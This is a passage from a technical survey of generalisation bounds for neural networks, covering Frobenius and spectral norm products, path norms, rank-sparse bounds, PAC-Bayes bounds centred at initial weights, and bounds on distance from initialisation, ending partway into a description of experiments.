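The factor $2^{L-1}$ is 512 for ten layers and about $5.6\times10^{14}$ for fifty, even if every $B_k$ is 1. It comes from the contraction step, where the 2 is in general unavoidable. Golowich and colleagues let the factors accumulate inside a logarithm instead. For any $\lambda>0$, the mean of a quantity $Z$ is at most $\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}$. They peel the layers inside the exponential and, writing $\Pi_F=\prod_kB_k$, arrive at

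$$n\,\mathfrak R_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^L\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda\Pi_F\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|}\Big)\le\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+\Pi_FR\sqrt n+\frac{\lambda\,\Pi_F^2R^2n}{2}.$$

The second inequality holds because $\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$ changes by at most $2R$ when one sign flips, so it rarely strays far from its mean. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathfrak R_S\le\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\,\Pi_F\,\frac{R}{\sqrt n}.$$

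For fifty layers the bracket is 9.3. The assumptions are the same as before.

A further result in the same paper removes $L$ altogether. If the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$, the complexity is at most of order

$$R\,\Pi_F\,\min\Big\{\frac{\sqrt{\ln(\Pi_F/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\Big\}$$

up to logarithms. In a very deep network with a bounded product of Frobenius norms, some layer must be close to a matrix of rank one, unless the network shrinks every input to almost nothing. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, and everything above it is then a function of one variable with limited slope, which adds little complexity however many layers it has. The price is the slower rate $n^{-1/4}$. The first term in the minimum is the smaller one only if $L$ exceeds $\sqrt n\,\ln(\Pi_F/\Gamma)$, so with 10,000 examples it helps only networks hundreds of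 layers deep.

Neither result removes the product of the layers' norms. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, then $\Pi_F=2^L$ and the bounds again grow exponentially with depth, as Golowich and colleagues acknowledge.

### Spectral norms in the product

A matrix with many singular values of similar size has a much larger Frobenius norm than spectral norm. For a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ rotation, which changes the length of no input, the two norms are 31.6 and 1. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, therefore put spectral norms in the product and moved the rest of the complexity into a separate factor. Let $\|W\|_{\rm row}$ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W$, and let $A_k$ be reference matrices chosen before seeing the data. The spectral complexity of a ReLU network is

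$$Q=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_\sigma\Big)\Bigg(\sum_{k=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_k-A_k\|_{\rm row}}{\|W_k\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all weights and all $\gamma>0$ at once, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, plus a term of order

$$\frac{R\,Q\ln m}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}$$

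up to further logarithms. The theorem covers any number of classes without a penalty for having many. The simplest choice is $A_k=0$, but the identity matrix suits networks whose layers make small changes to their input, and the initial weights are another option.

The proof covers the network layer by layer, using the sampling lemma that Bartlett used in 1996. It covers the outputs of layer $k$ to within a distance $\varepsilon_k$, and the logarithm of the number of matrices needed is proportional to $\|W_k-A_k\|_{\rm row}^2/\varepsilon_k^2$. Later layers can multiply this error by at most the product of their spectral norms. The unusual exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ come from dividing a fixed total error among the layers so that the whole cover is as small as possible.

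As with linear predictors, rescaling the weights does not change the bound, because multiplying every layer by 10 multiplies both $Q$ and the margins by $10^L$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls this normalisation critical. Frobenius norms must be normalised too, so *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) measures capacity by $\prod_k4\|W_k\|_F^2/\gamma^2$.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least a constant times $R\prod_k\|W_k\|_\sigma/\sqrt n$ when all inputs have length $R$, so an upper bound on this complexity must keep the product of spectral norms in $Q$. Their lower bound does not include the second factor of $Q$, which is at least $L^{3/2}$ when $A_k=0$ because the row lengths of a matrix add up to at least its spectral norm.

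### One hidden layer: spectral against Frobenius

*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) shows that the second factor is not an artefact and that limiting the spectral norms is not enough. Golowich and colleagues had already found a factor of $\sqrt m$ in the Rademacher complexity, but their construction needs several outputs. Rademacher complexity can also be large merely because outputs are large, which may not matter for a bounded loss. Vardi and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the fat-shattering dimension, which does imply a lower bound on the number of examples that learning requires.

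Their networks compute $u^\top[Wx]_+$ with $\|u\|\le b$. If $\|W\|_\sigma\le B$ and the input dimension is large enough, these networks can shatter a number of points of order

$$\frac{(bBR)^2\,m}{\gamma^2}$$

at scale $\gamma$, provided that $bBR/\gamma$ is not too small. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the width. If instead $\|W\|_F\le B$, then $(bBR)^2/\gamma^2$ examples, up to logarithms, bring the Rademacher complexity below $\gamma$ at any width. This upper bound also holds for non-homogeneous activations, provided that they have limited slope and are zero at zero.

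The counterexample uses random signs. Take $n\ge m$ orthogonal inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of length $R$, and an $m\times n$ matrix $V$ with entries $\pm1$, about half of each sign in every column. For a desired pattern $y_i\in\{0,1\}$, let

$$W=\frac{s}{R^2}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,v_ix_i^\top,\qquad u=\frac{b}{\sqrt m}(1,\dots,1),$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $V$ and $s$ is a small number.

- Because the inputs are orthogonal, $Wx_i=s\,y_iv_i$. If $y_i=0$, the hidden layer receives zeros and the output is 0.
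- If $y_i=1$, about half the hidden units receive $+s$ and half receive $-s$. A linear network would add these up to roughly zero. The ReLU deletes the negative half, so the output is about $bs\sqrt m/2$.
- The spectral norm of a random sign matrix is only of order $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$, because its columns point in unrelated directions. The limit $\|W\|_\sigma\le B$ therefore allows $s$ to be of order $BR/\sqrt n$.

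The gap between the two outputs is then of order $bBR\sqrt{m/n}$, which stays above $2\gamma$ until $n$ reaches the order of $(bBR)^2m/\gamma^2$. The Frobenius norm depends only on the lengths of the columns, not their directions. When half or more of the $y_i$ are 1, $\|W\|_F$ is of order $B\sqrt m$, so a Frobenius limit of $B$ rules out the construction.

The example depends on the kink of the ReLU at zero and on complete freedom in choosing $W$. Without either one, a bound on the spectral norm can be enough. For a smooth activation with power series $\sum_{j\ge1}a_jz^j$, Vardi and colleagues show that $\big(b\sum_j|a_j|(BR)^j/\gamma\big)^2$ examples suffice, whatever the width. However, the sum can be huge. For a smoothed ReLU it grows exponentially in $(BR)^2$, and it grows faster as the smoothed function gets closer to the ReLU. In a convolutional layer, every hidden unit applies the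 same small filter to a different patch of the input. If no input coordinate belongs to more than $O$ patches, then $2O(bBR/\gamma)^2$ examples suffice, because the spectral norm of $W$ is at least the Euclidean norm of the filter.

The lower bound also needs a high input dimension. For ReLU networks with bounded Frobenius norm and fixed input dimension $d$, Vardi and colleagues can shatter only about $\min\{md,\ bBR\sqrt d/\gamma\}$ points, and it is not known whether the true sample size is that small.

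### Rescaling a unit and the path norm

All the norms so far measure the weights, but generalisation depends only on the function the network computes. For a single hidden unit $a[\langle w,x\rangle]_+$, multiplying $w$ by $c>0$ and dividing $a$ by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. If $\|w\|=|a|=1$ and $c=100$, this rescaling raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to just over 10,000.

Rescaling a unit does not change its product $|a|\,\|w\|$, but it can change the product of the layer norms when there are several units. For example, if two units have $\|w_1\|=\|w_2\|=a_1=a_2=1$, both layer norms are $\sqrt2$ and their product is 2. Rescaling only the first unit by $c=100$ changes the norms to $\sqrt{100^2+1}$ and $\sqrt{0.01^2+1}$. Their product is now about 100, so the Frobenius bound is about fifty times larger for the same function.

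The path norm repairs this. For a two-layer network $f(x)=\sum_ja_j[\langle w_j,x\rangle]_+$ it is

$$\sum_{j=1}^m|a_j|\,\|w_j\|,$$

which is 2 before and after the rescaling. Since $2|a_j|\|w_j\|\le a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2$, with equality when the two sizes agree, the path norm is half the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach. After that balancing, both layer norms equal the square root of the path norm. The peeling bound then gives, for all two-layer networks with path norm at most $B$,

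$$\mathfrak R_S\le\frac{2BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The version for deeper networks multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. If this sum is at most $B$, Neyshabur and colleagues bound the complexity by $2^LB\,R_\infty\sqrt{\ln(2d)/n}$, even when connections skip layers.

With one input variable, each hidden unit contributes a kink where the slope changes by $|a_jw_j|$, so the path norm is at least the total change of slope. Suppose $n$ inputs are evenly spaced on $[0,1]$ with random labels $\pm1$. The slope between neighbours with opposite labels is about $2n$, and a function through all the labels has a total change of slope of about $2n^2$ on average. For $n=1{,}000$ that is two million, which makes the bound useless. The function $|2x-1|$ has a total change of slope of only 4. Memorising random labels therefore requires large weights in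 this case, so a norm-adaptive bound can differ between the two fits even when the number of parameters is the same.

### Infinite width and regression

Since the path-norm bound does not involve $m$, the width can go to infinity. Let each hidden unit's weight vector $w$ have length 1, and treat the bias as the weight of a constant input. The networks of any width with path norm at most $B$, together with their limits, form the set of all mixtures of the functions $\pm B[\langle w,x\rangle]_+$. The variation space consists of every function that belongs to this set for some finite $B$, and the smallest such $B$ is the function's variation norm. Each of these sets is convex, because placing two networks side by side and halving their output weights gives their average. Despite this convexity, Neyshabur and colleagues show that, under standard hardness assumptions, no method can learn such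 classes in time polynomial in the norm limit $B$.

In regression, a norm limit can take over the role that the number of active weights plays in the results of Schmidt-Hieber and of Kohler and Langer. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks*, study least squares over two-layer networks with a limited path norm. The width only has to be large enough, and it may far exceed the number of examples. If the unknown function lies in the variation space, the expected squared error falls as

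$$n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$$

up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator has a better worst case. The exponent is 0.8 for $d=1$ and still 0.507 for $d=100$. For functions with smoothness $\alpha<(d+3)/2$, where $\alpha=1$ means Lipschitz, the rate is $n^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$, again minimax up to logarithms. With $d=100$ and $\alpha=1$ that exponent is only 0.02. Functions of this second kind need not have a finite variation norm, so $B$ has to rise with $n$.

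Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks with applications to regression and GANs*, treat deep networks with a limit $B$ on a product of layer norms. Such networks approximate functions of smoothness $\alpha$ to within an error of order $B^{-\alpha/(d+1)}$, and their Rademacher complexity is of order $B/\sqrt n$. Balancing the squared approximation error against the complexity gives

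$$n^{-\alpha/(d+2\alpha+1)} .$$

For Lipschitz functions of one variable, this rate is $n^{-1/4}$, much slower than the minimax rate of $n^{-2/3}$. Part of the gap comes from the proof, since a bound on the complexity of the whole class can never give a rate faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Yang and Zhou avoid this limit by measuring the complexity of only those functions close to the true one.

### Layers of low rank

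Trained weight matrices are often close to low rank, and weight decay may be one reason. In a network without activations, the layers multiply to a single matrix $A$. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces $A$ with $L$ layers is $L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $A$. As $L$ grows, $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$ approaches the rank of $A$. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, start from this fact and prove bounds for networks with activations that improve when the rank is low.

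They measure each layer by $\|W\|_{{\rm sc},p}^p=\sum_is_i(W)^p$, which is the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$ and tends to the rank as $p\to0$. For layers of width $m$, ReLU activations and zero reference matrices, and with the loss treated as bounded with constant slope, the gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln}\left[\sum_{k=1}^L\Big(R\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_\sigma\Big)^{\frac{2p_k}{p_k+2}}\left(\frac{\|W_k\|_{{\rm sc},p_k}^{p_k}}{\|W_k\|_\sigma^{p_k}}\right)^{\frac{2}{p_k+2}}m^{1+\frac{p_k}{p_k+2}}\right]^{1/2}$$

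up to logarithms. The bound holds for all choices of the $p_k$ at once, so one can pick the best for each layer after training. As every $p_k$ tends to 0, the product of spectral norms drops out of the main term, and for layers of rank $r$ the necessary number of examples is of order $L^2rm$. A matrix of rank $r$ has about $2rm$ free parameters, so this end of the scale is a parameter count that takes the rank into account. Larger $p_k$ bring the norms back in.

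The table compares the bounds on an idealised network. Every layer has width $m$ and rank $r$, with non-zero singular values all equal to $s$ and rows of equal length. Each entry is the order of $n$ at which the bound reaches 1 when $R=\gamma=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers are for $m=1{,}000$, $L=10$ and $r=10$.

| Bound | Examples needed | $s=1$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius product (Golowich and colleagues) | $L(s^2r)^L$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{17}$ |
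| Spectral complexity (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky) | $L^3rm\,s^{2L}$ | $10^7$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Rank-sparse, $p_k\to0$ (Ledent and colleagues) | $L^2rm$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
| Parameter count | $L^2m^2$ | $10^8$ | $10^8$ |

At $s=1$ the spectral bound already benefits from the low rank, and the newer bound improves on it only by a factor of $L$. The advantage is much larger when the layers stretch their inputs, because the other two norm bounds then grow exponentially with depth. However, real weight matrices have only approximately low rank, so the $p_k$ have to stay above 0. Even in the ideal case, a million examples is a lot to require for a network with ten million weights.

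### Where the limit comes from

The most direct way to keep the trained weights inside a fixed ball is projection. After each gradient step that leaves the ball, the algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest point inside it. The fixed-ball bound then applies directly. But this method requires choosing the radius $B$ before seeing the data, and if $B$ is too small, the network cannot fit the training set.

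Weight decay sets a softer limit. As with linear predictors, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of all squared weights keeps that sum to at most $\ln2/\lambda$ under the logistic loss, so the path norm of a two-layer network is at most $\ln2/(2\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.0001$ this is about 3,500. With $n=10{,}000$ and $R=1$, the complexity bound is then 69, which is too large to be useful. At $\lambda=0.01$ it is 0.69. These are worst cases, and a norm-adaptive bound can use the actual norm, which may be much smaller. Bartlett saw the 1996 results as support for weight decay, but Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found that weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins of an image network trained on CIFAR10.

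Could the data impose a limit without any help from the training method? Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021), in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that they can if no output weight is negative. Consider $\sum_ja_j[\langle w_j,x\rangle]_+$ with $a_j\ge0$ and, after rescaling, $\|w_j\|=1$, so that the sum of the output weights is the path norm. Let $\mu$ be a positive number such that $[\langle w,x\rangle]_+$ has mean at least $\mu$ for every unit vector $w$, and let $M$ be the mean of $|y|$. Under mild conditions on the tails of the inputs, and with a number of examples of order $d\ln d$, the following holds with high probability for every such network whose mean squared training error is at most $\tau^2$:

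$$\sum_ja_j\le\frac{4(\tau+2M)}{\mu}.$$

For standard Gaussian inputs $\mu=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$, so $\tau=0.1$ and $M=1$ give a limit of about 21. The width and the training algorithm play no part.

The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the average prediction on the training set. A small training error keeps this average close to the average label, and therefore below $\tau+2M$. A covering argument over all directions $w$ shows that every possible hidden unit has an average output of at least $\mu/4$ on the sample. Nothing in the sum over hidden units is negative, so the units cannot cancel each other and the average prediction is at least $\frac\mu4\sum_ja_j$.

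The conclusion fails without the sign condition. Adding two identical hidden units with output weights $+\nu$ and $-\nu$ leaves the function and the training error unchanged but increases the path norm by $2\nu$, where $\nu$ can be arbitrarily large. The condition also severely restricts what the network can compute. A sum of ReLU units with non-negative weights is a convex, non-negative function of its input, so it cannot represent even a single bump.

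Gamarnik and colleagues derive generalisation guarantees from the limit on the output weights. These need about $d\ln^2d$ examples for step functions and for sigmoid units whose input weights are at most polynomially large in $d$, but about $d^6\ln^3d$ for ReLU units. The sixth power seems to arise because their proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, which requires bounded units. For inputs of length about $\sqrt d$ and a bounded loss of limited slope, inserting the same limit into $2BR/\sqrt n$ would give a bound that needs only on the order of $d$ examples, although the limit itself needs $d\ln d$.

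## Bounds that measure distance from the initial weights

Training starts from random weights, which already have a large norm in a wide network. In a layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs whose weights have variance $1/m$, the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt m$ before training, or 100 at $m=10{,}000$. A product of Frobenius norms includes this initial norm, which doesn't depend on the data, so the product can be misleading. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Generalization in Deep Networks* that, with high probability over the random draw, an untrained network of depth $L$ has a generalisation gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ at any width, while the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows like $m^{L-2}$.

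The remedy is to centre the ball at the initial weights $W^0$ and limit the distance from initialisation, $\|W-W^0\|_F$. For linear predictors, the complexity is still at most $BR/\sqrt n$ wherever the centre lies, because the centre $w^0$ adds the same term, $\langle w^0,\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\rangle$, for every $w$ in the ball, and this term averages to zero over the random signs. Networks are harder to analyse, but their bounds could be much tighter if trained weights stay close to their initial values.

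### How far the weights move

A rough calculation suggests that they can. Suppose a two-layer network has $m$ hidden units and output weights $\pm1/\sqrt m$. For an input $x$ of length 1, move each hidden weight vector a distance $t/\sqrt m$ in the direction $x$ or $-x$, depending on the sign of its output weight. About half of the units are active on $x$, and each of these changes the output by $t/m$, so the output changes by about $t/2$. The total distance is $\sqrt{m\cdot t^2/m}=t$ at any width, while the norm of the initial weights grows like $\sqrt m$.

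Nagarajan and Kolter measured the distance in networks with four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In one set of runs, training stopped only when 99% of the MNIST images had a margin of at least 10, so that networks of different widths had done comparable work. The distance stayed roughly constant as the width grew, or even fell. In some of the widest networks it rose slightly, at a logarithmic rate. It also increased with the share of wrong labels in the training set, and more steeply when the set was larger. Memorising therefore takes the weights further than learning a real pattern does, which is what a useful measure of complexity should register. (The distance also grows with $n$ when all the labels are correct.)

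Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) studied the two layers of a shallow ReLU network separately in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*. They trained networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units on three image datasets, without weight decay or dropout, until the loss reached 0.01 or they had made 1,000 passes over the data. On CIFAR10, 128 units were enough to fit the training set perfectly, yet wider networks still did better on test images. As the width grew, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer eventually rose, while its distance from initialisation fell. The trained weight vectors were almost orthogonal to their initial values in small networks and almost aligned with them in large ones. In the output layer, by contrast, the norm and the distance from initialisation were nearly equal, and both fell. Neyshabur and colleagues explain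 the pattern by considering the limit of infinite width, where a random hidden layer already contains every possible feature and training only has to select among them.

### A Gaussian centred at the initial weights

The earliest useful bound of this kind came from PAC-Bayes theory, which concerns randomised networks. Such a network draws its weights afresh from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. One fixes another distribution $P$, the prior, before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds for every $Q$ at once, including one chosen after training:

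$$F(Q)\le F_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $F(Q)$ and $F_S(Q)$ are the average error rates over the random weights, on new data and on the training set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the mean under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. If $P$ is a Gaussian centred at the initial weights $w^0$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and $Q$ is the same Gaussian moved to the trained weights $w$, then

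$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w^0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If $n=10{,}000$ and we ignore the logarithm, a gap of 0.1 allows a distance of $20\sigma$ from the initial weights. A larger $\sigma$ lowers the penalty but perturbs the network more, which raises the training error. The bound is therefore best when the trained weights lie in a broad region of good solutions close to the initial weights.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to ReLU networks with up to three hidden layers, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, they adjusted the centre of $Q$ and a separate variance for each weight to minimise the bound. They chose the prior's variance from a grid and accounted for the choice with a union bound. For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million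 parameters, the bounds on the error rate were between 0.161 and 0.223. The test errors of the randomised networks were about 0.03.

The smallest bound was for a network with 471,000 parameters, a divergence of 5,144 and a training error of 0.028. The formula above gives 0.245 for this network, and Dziugaite and Roy get 0.161 with a sharper version that replaces the square root. A network of the same size trained on random labels had a divergence of 201,131 and a vacuous bound.

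Centring the prior at zero instead of at the initial weights would make the divergence much larger. The initial weights in these experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so for the 471,000-parameter network their squared norm was roughly 580. At the prior variance from which the optimisation started, about 0.0025, a centre at zero would add over 100,000 to the divergence, twice the number of training images, even if the weights had not moved at all. Dziugaite and Roy explain their choice of centre by symmetry. Reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has an enormous number of copies spread around the origin. The random initial weights break this symmetry, and training is unlikely to undo that.

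The prior can be centred at the random initial weights because they are drawn independently of the training data, as *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) points out. For networks with three hidden layers and priors centred this way, it reports a bound of 0.02 on MNIST and a best test error of 0.014. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (2019) reports that moving the centre from zero to the initial weights was the main change that made vacuous bounds non-vacuous. Using a single common variance worked almost as well as tuning the variances separately.

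These bounds apply to a randomised network, after an optimisation that ordinary training does not include. How much they explain is also disputed. A strong PAC-Bayes bound requires a prior that already gives enough probability to good predictors, and *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) concludes that such a bound shows that generalisation occurs but gives no insight into why. In thirteen of fourteen published cases that it cites, a simple bound from held-out test data gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. For ordinary, non-randomised networks, Nagarajan and Kolter note that re-centring the existing PAC-Bayes analysis of spectral norms improves it by a factor of $\sqrt m$, but some dependence on the width remains.

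### Why earlier proofs cannot simply move the centre

The peeling argument uses the scaling property $[cu]_+=c[u]_+$ to pull the length of each weight vector out of the ReLU. The change in a unit's output,

$$[\langle w_j,x\rangle]_+-[\langle w_j^0,x\rangle]_+,$$

does not scale in this way. Take a single input $x=1$ and an initial weight of 1. Moving the weight to 0 changes the output by $-1$, and moving it twice as far, to $-1$, still changes it by $-1$. Each unit also has its own centre, so the units no longer share one set of functions.

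Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky could use reference matrices because their covering argument does not need this property. But they measure the distance as the sum of the row lengths of $W-W^0$. If all $m$ units move equally far, this sum is $\sqrt m$ times the Frobenius distance, or 512 times at $m=2^{18}$.

Nagarajan and Kolter solved the problem for networks without activations. For deep linear networks within a distance $B$ of their random initial weights, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order $Lc^L(B+1)^LR/\sqrt n$, where $c$ is at most logarithmic. The width drops out because the initial matrices have spectral norms of order 1, even though their Frobenius norms are large. They left the problem open for ReLU networks.

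For two layers, Neyshabur and colleagues got round the missing scaling property by setting limits for every hidden unit separately. Let $v_j$ be the output weight of unit $j$, and suppose that $|v_j|\le\alpha_j$ and $\|w_j-w_j^0\|\le\beta_j$, with all these limits fixed in advance. The worst case over the network then splits into a separate worst case for each unit, and the proof never has to pull a length out of the ReLU. Write $\|X\|_F$ for $(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2)^{1/2}$. For a single output, the complexity is at most a constant times

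$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_j\Big(\beta_j\|X\|_F+\Big(\sum_i\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The difficulty arises again when the limits have to adapt to the trained weights, because there are now $2m$ numbers to guess instead of one. The union bound over their possible values adds a term of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. A variant of the theorem removes this term for very wide networks but has larger norms elsewhere in the bound. In the paper's experiments, this was the only norm-based bound that kept falling as the network grew, as the test error did. It was still very loose, requiring far more examples than the training set contained.

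### Smooth activations

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, removed the $\sqrt{m/n}$ term for smooth activations. Consider the networks $\sum_jv_j\,\phi(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$ with $\|v\|\le b$, $\|W-W^0\|_F\le B$ and $\|W^0\|_\sigma\le B_0$. The activation $\phi$ is zero at zero and has a slope of at most 1 in size, and the slope itself changes by at most $\mu$ when the input changes by 1. If $BR\ge2$, the complexity falls below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ reaches

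$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+bR\big(B_0+(\mu+1)B(1+B_0R)\big)\Big)^2$$

up to logarithms. Neither the width nor the input dimension appears.

The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. A smoothed ReLU that spreads the jump over an interval of length $\tau$ has $\mu$ of about $1/\tau$, so the number of examples needed grows like $1/\tau^2$ as the smoothed function approaches the ReLU. Magen and Shamir do not know whether the condition is needed. They mention a bound by Daniely and Granot that does not require it but still depends logarithmically on the width and the input dimension.

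Any such theorem must depend on the initial spectral norm $B_0$. If $\phi$ is the identity and $B=0$, the hidden layer cannot move and the network computes $\langle v,W^0x\rangle$. With $b=1$, these networks can include every linear predictor of norm up to $B_0$, a class with complexity of order $B_0R/\sqrt n$.

Moving the centre away from zero can remove the guarantee entirely when a general function replaces the unit-by-unit activation. Let $f$ be any fixed function of the whole hidden vector $Wx$ whose output changes by no more than its input does. With the ball centred at $W^0=0$, Magen and Shamir find that the number of examples needed is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms in the exponent, but independent of the width. With a non-zero centre, no finite number of examples is enough in general. For every $n$ and every $\varepsilon\le1/4$, they construct an initial matrix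 of spectral norm only $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ such that the matrices within distance 1 of it can shatter $n$ points at scale $\varepsilon$.

In this construction, $W^0x_i$ encodes the index $i$, and the permitted change to the matrix adds a code for the list of desired labels. The fixed function $f$ then looks up the $i$-th label. If the centre is zero, $W^0x_i = 0$, so encoding the index would use up part of the permitted change. A network with ordinary activations cannot perform this lookup in one layer, because each unit's activation depends only on that unit's own input.

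A variant of the example has a convex $f$. Uniform convergence over the ball still fails, so there is no useful guarantee for the whole class, but there is one for stochastic gradient descent. If the loss is a convex function of $Wx$ with slope at most $\rho$, and inputs have length at most 1, one pass gets within $B\rho/\sqrt n$ of the best expected loss in the ball, for any centre and any width.

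### The path norm of the distance

Lei and Xie handle the ReLU, and every other activation of limited slope, in two-layer networks. They measure movement by a path norm in which the distance from initialisation replaces the length of each hidden weight vector:

$$\kappa(W,v)=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\| .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\kappa$ is at most $\|v\|\,\|W-W^0\|_F$. It can be smaller than this bound by a factor of $\sqrt m$, for example when all output weights have size $1/\sqrt m$ and only one hidden unit moves from its initial weights.

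For ReLU networks with one output, $\|v\|\le b$, $\|W-W^0\|_F\le B$ and $\kappa(W,v)\le\bar\kappa$, the theorem gives

$$\mathfrak R_S\le\frac bn\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n[\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle]_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\bar\kappa\left(\frac{(2+\sqrt5)\|X\|_F}{n}+\frac{c_m\big\|\sum_ix_ix_i^\top\big\|_\sigma^{1/2}}{n}\right),$$

where $c_m$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln m}$. The first term depends on the initial hidden layer and not on how far it moves. The second is proportional to the movement. When all inputs have length at most $R$, it is at most of order $\bar\kappa R\sqrt{\ln m}/\sqrt n$.

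The proof finds a substitute for the missing scaling property:

1. Split the network into $\sum_jv_j[\langle w_j^0,x\rangle]_+$, which uses the initial hidden layer, and the sum of the changes $v_j\big([\langle w_j,x\rangle]_+-[\langle w_j^0,x\rangle]_+\big)$. The former is a linear predictor on fixed random features and gives the first term of the bound.
2. Choose a threshold $a$. For the units that moved at most $a$, the limit on $\|v\|$ is enough. Each such unit can match the random signs only about as well as a linear predictor of length $a$ can, and together they contribute at most $\sqrt{5m}\,a\,b\,\|X\|_F/n$.
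3. For the units that moved further, divide each change by the distance $\|w_j-w_j^0\|$ and multiply by it outside. The weights $|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|$ add up to at most $\bar\kappa$, so only the largest of the divided changes matters.
4. Sort the possible distances into shells from $a$ to $2a$, from $2a$ to $4a$ and so on. Within a shell the distance varies by at most a factor of 2, so dividing by it does little harm. The union over $m$ units and the shells costs the factor $c_m$.
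5. Set $a=\bar\kappa/(b\sqrt m)$. The contribution of the units that moved little is then $\sqrt5\,\bar\kappa\,\|X\|_F/n$, and the width cancels.

The threshold is needed because there would otherwise be infinitely many shells near zero. A further union bound over integer limits for $\|v\|$, $\|W-W^0\|_F$ and $\kappa$ turns the result into a norm-adaptive bound. No $\sqrt{m/n}$ term appears because this union bound covers only three limits, compared with $2m$ in the unit-by-unit bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

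Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks when only $\|v\|\le b$ and $\|W-W^0\|_F\le B$ hold. Let $r_0$ be the length of the shortest initial weight vector. If $B\ge r_0$, then

$$\mathfrak R_S\ge\frac{(B-r_0)\,b}{4\sqrt2\,n}\|X\|_F+\frac{b}{2\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n[\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle]_+^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The proof needs only two small subclasses. In one, a single unit receives all the output weight, and its weight vector moves from $w_j^0$ to any vector of length at most $B-r_0$. In the other, the hidden layer stays at its initial values and only the output weights vary. The largest possible $\kappa$ in this class is $Bb$, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor when $B$ is well above $r_0$. They do not show whether the upper bound can be improved when $\bar\kappa$ is much smaller than $Bb$, the case where the path norm is supposed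 to help.

### A bound below 1 for 268 million weights

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary classification tasks: distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with $n=13{,}007$ images enlarged to $32\times32$ pixels, and distinguishing aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR10, with 10,000 images. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained two-layer ReLU networks by stochastic gradient descent, using five random seeds. The widths ranged from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$ on MNIST and from $2^6$ to $2^{17}$ on CIFAR10. At width $2^{18}$, the hidden layer alone has 268 million weights.

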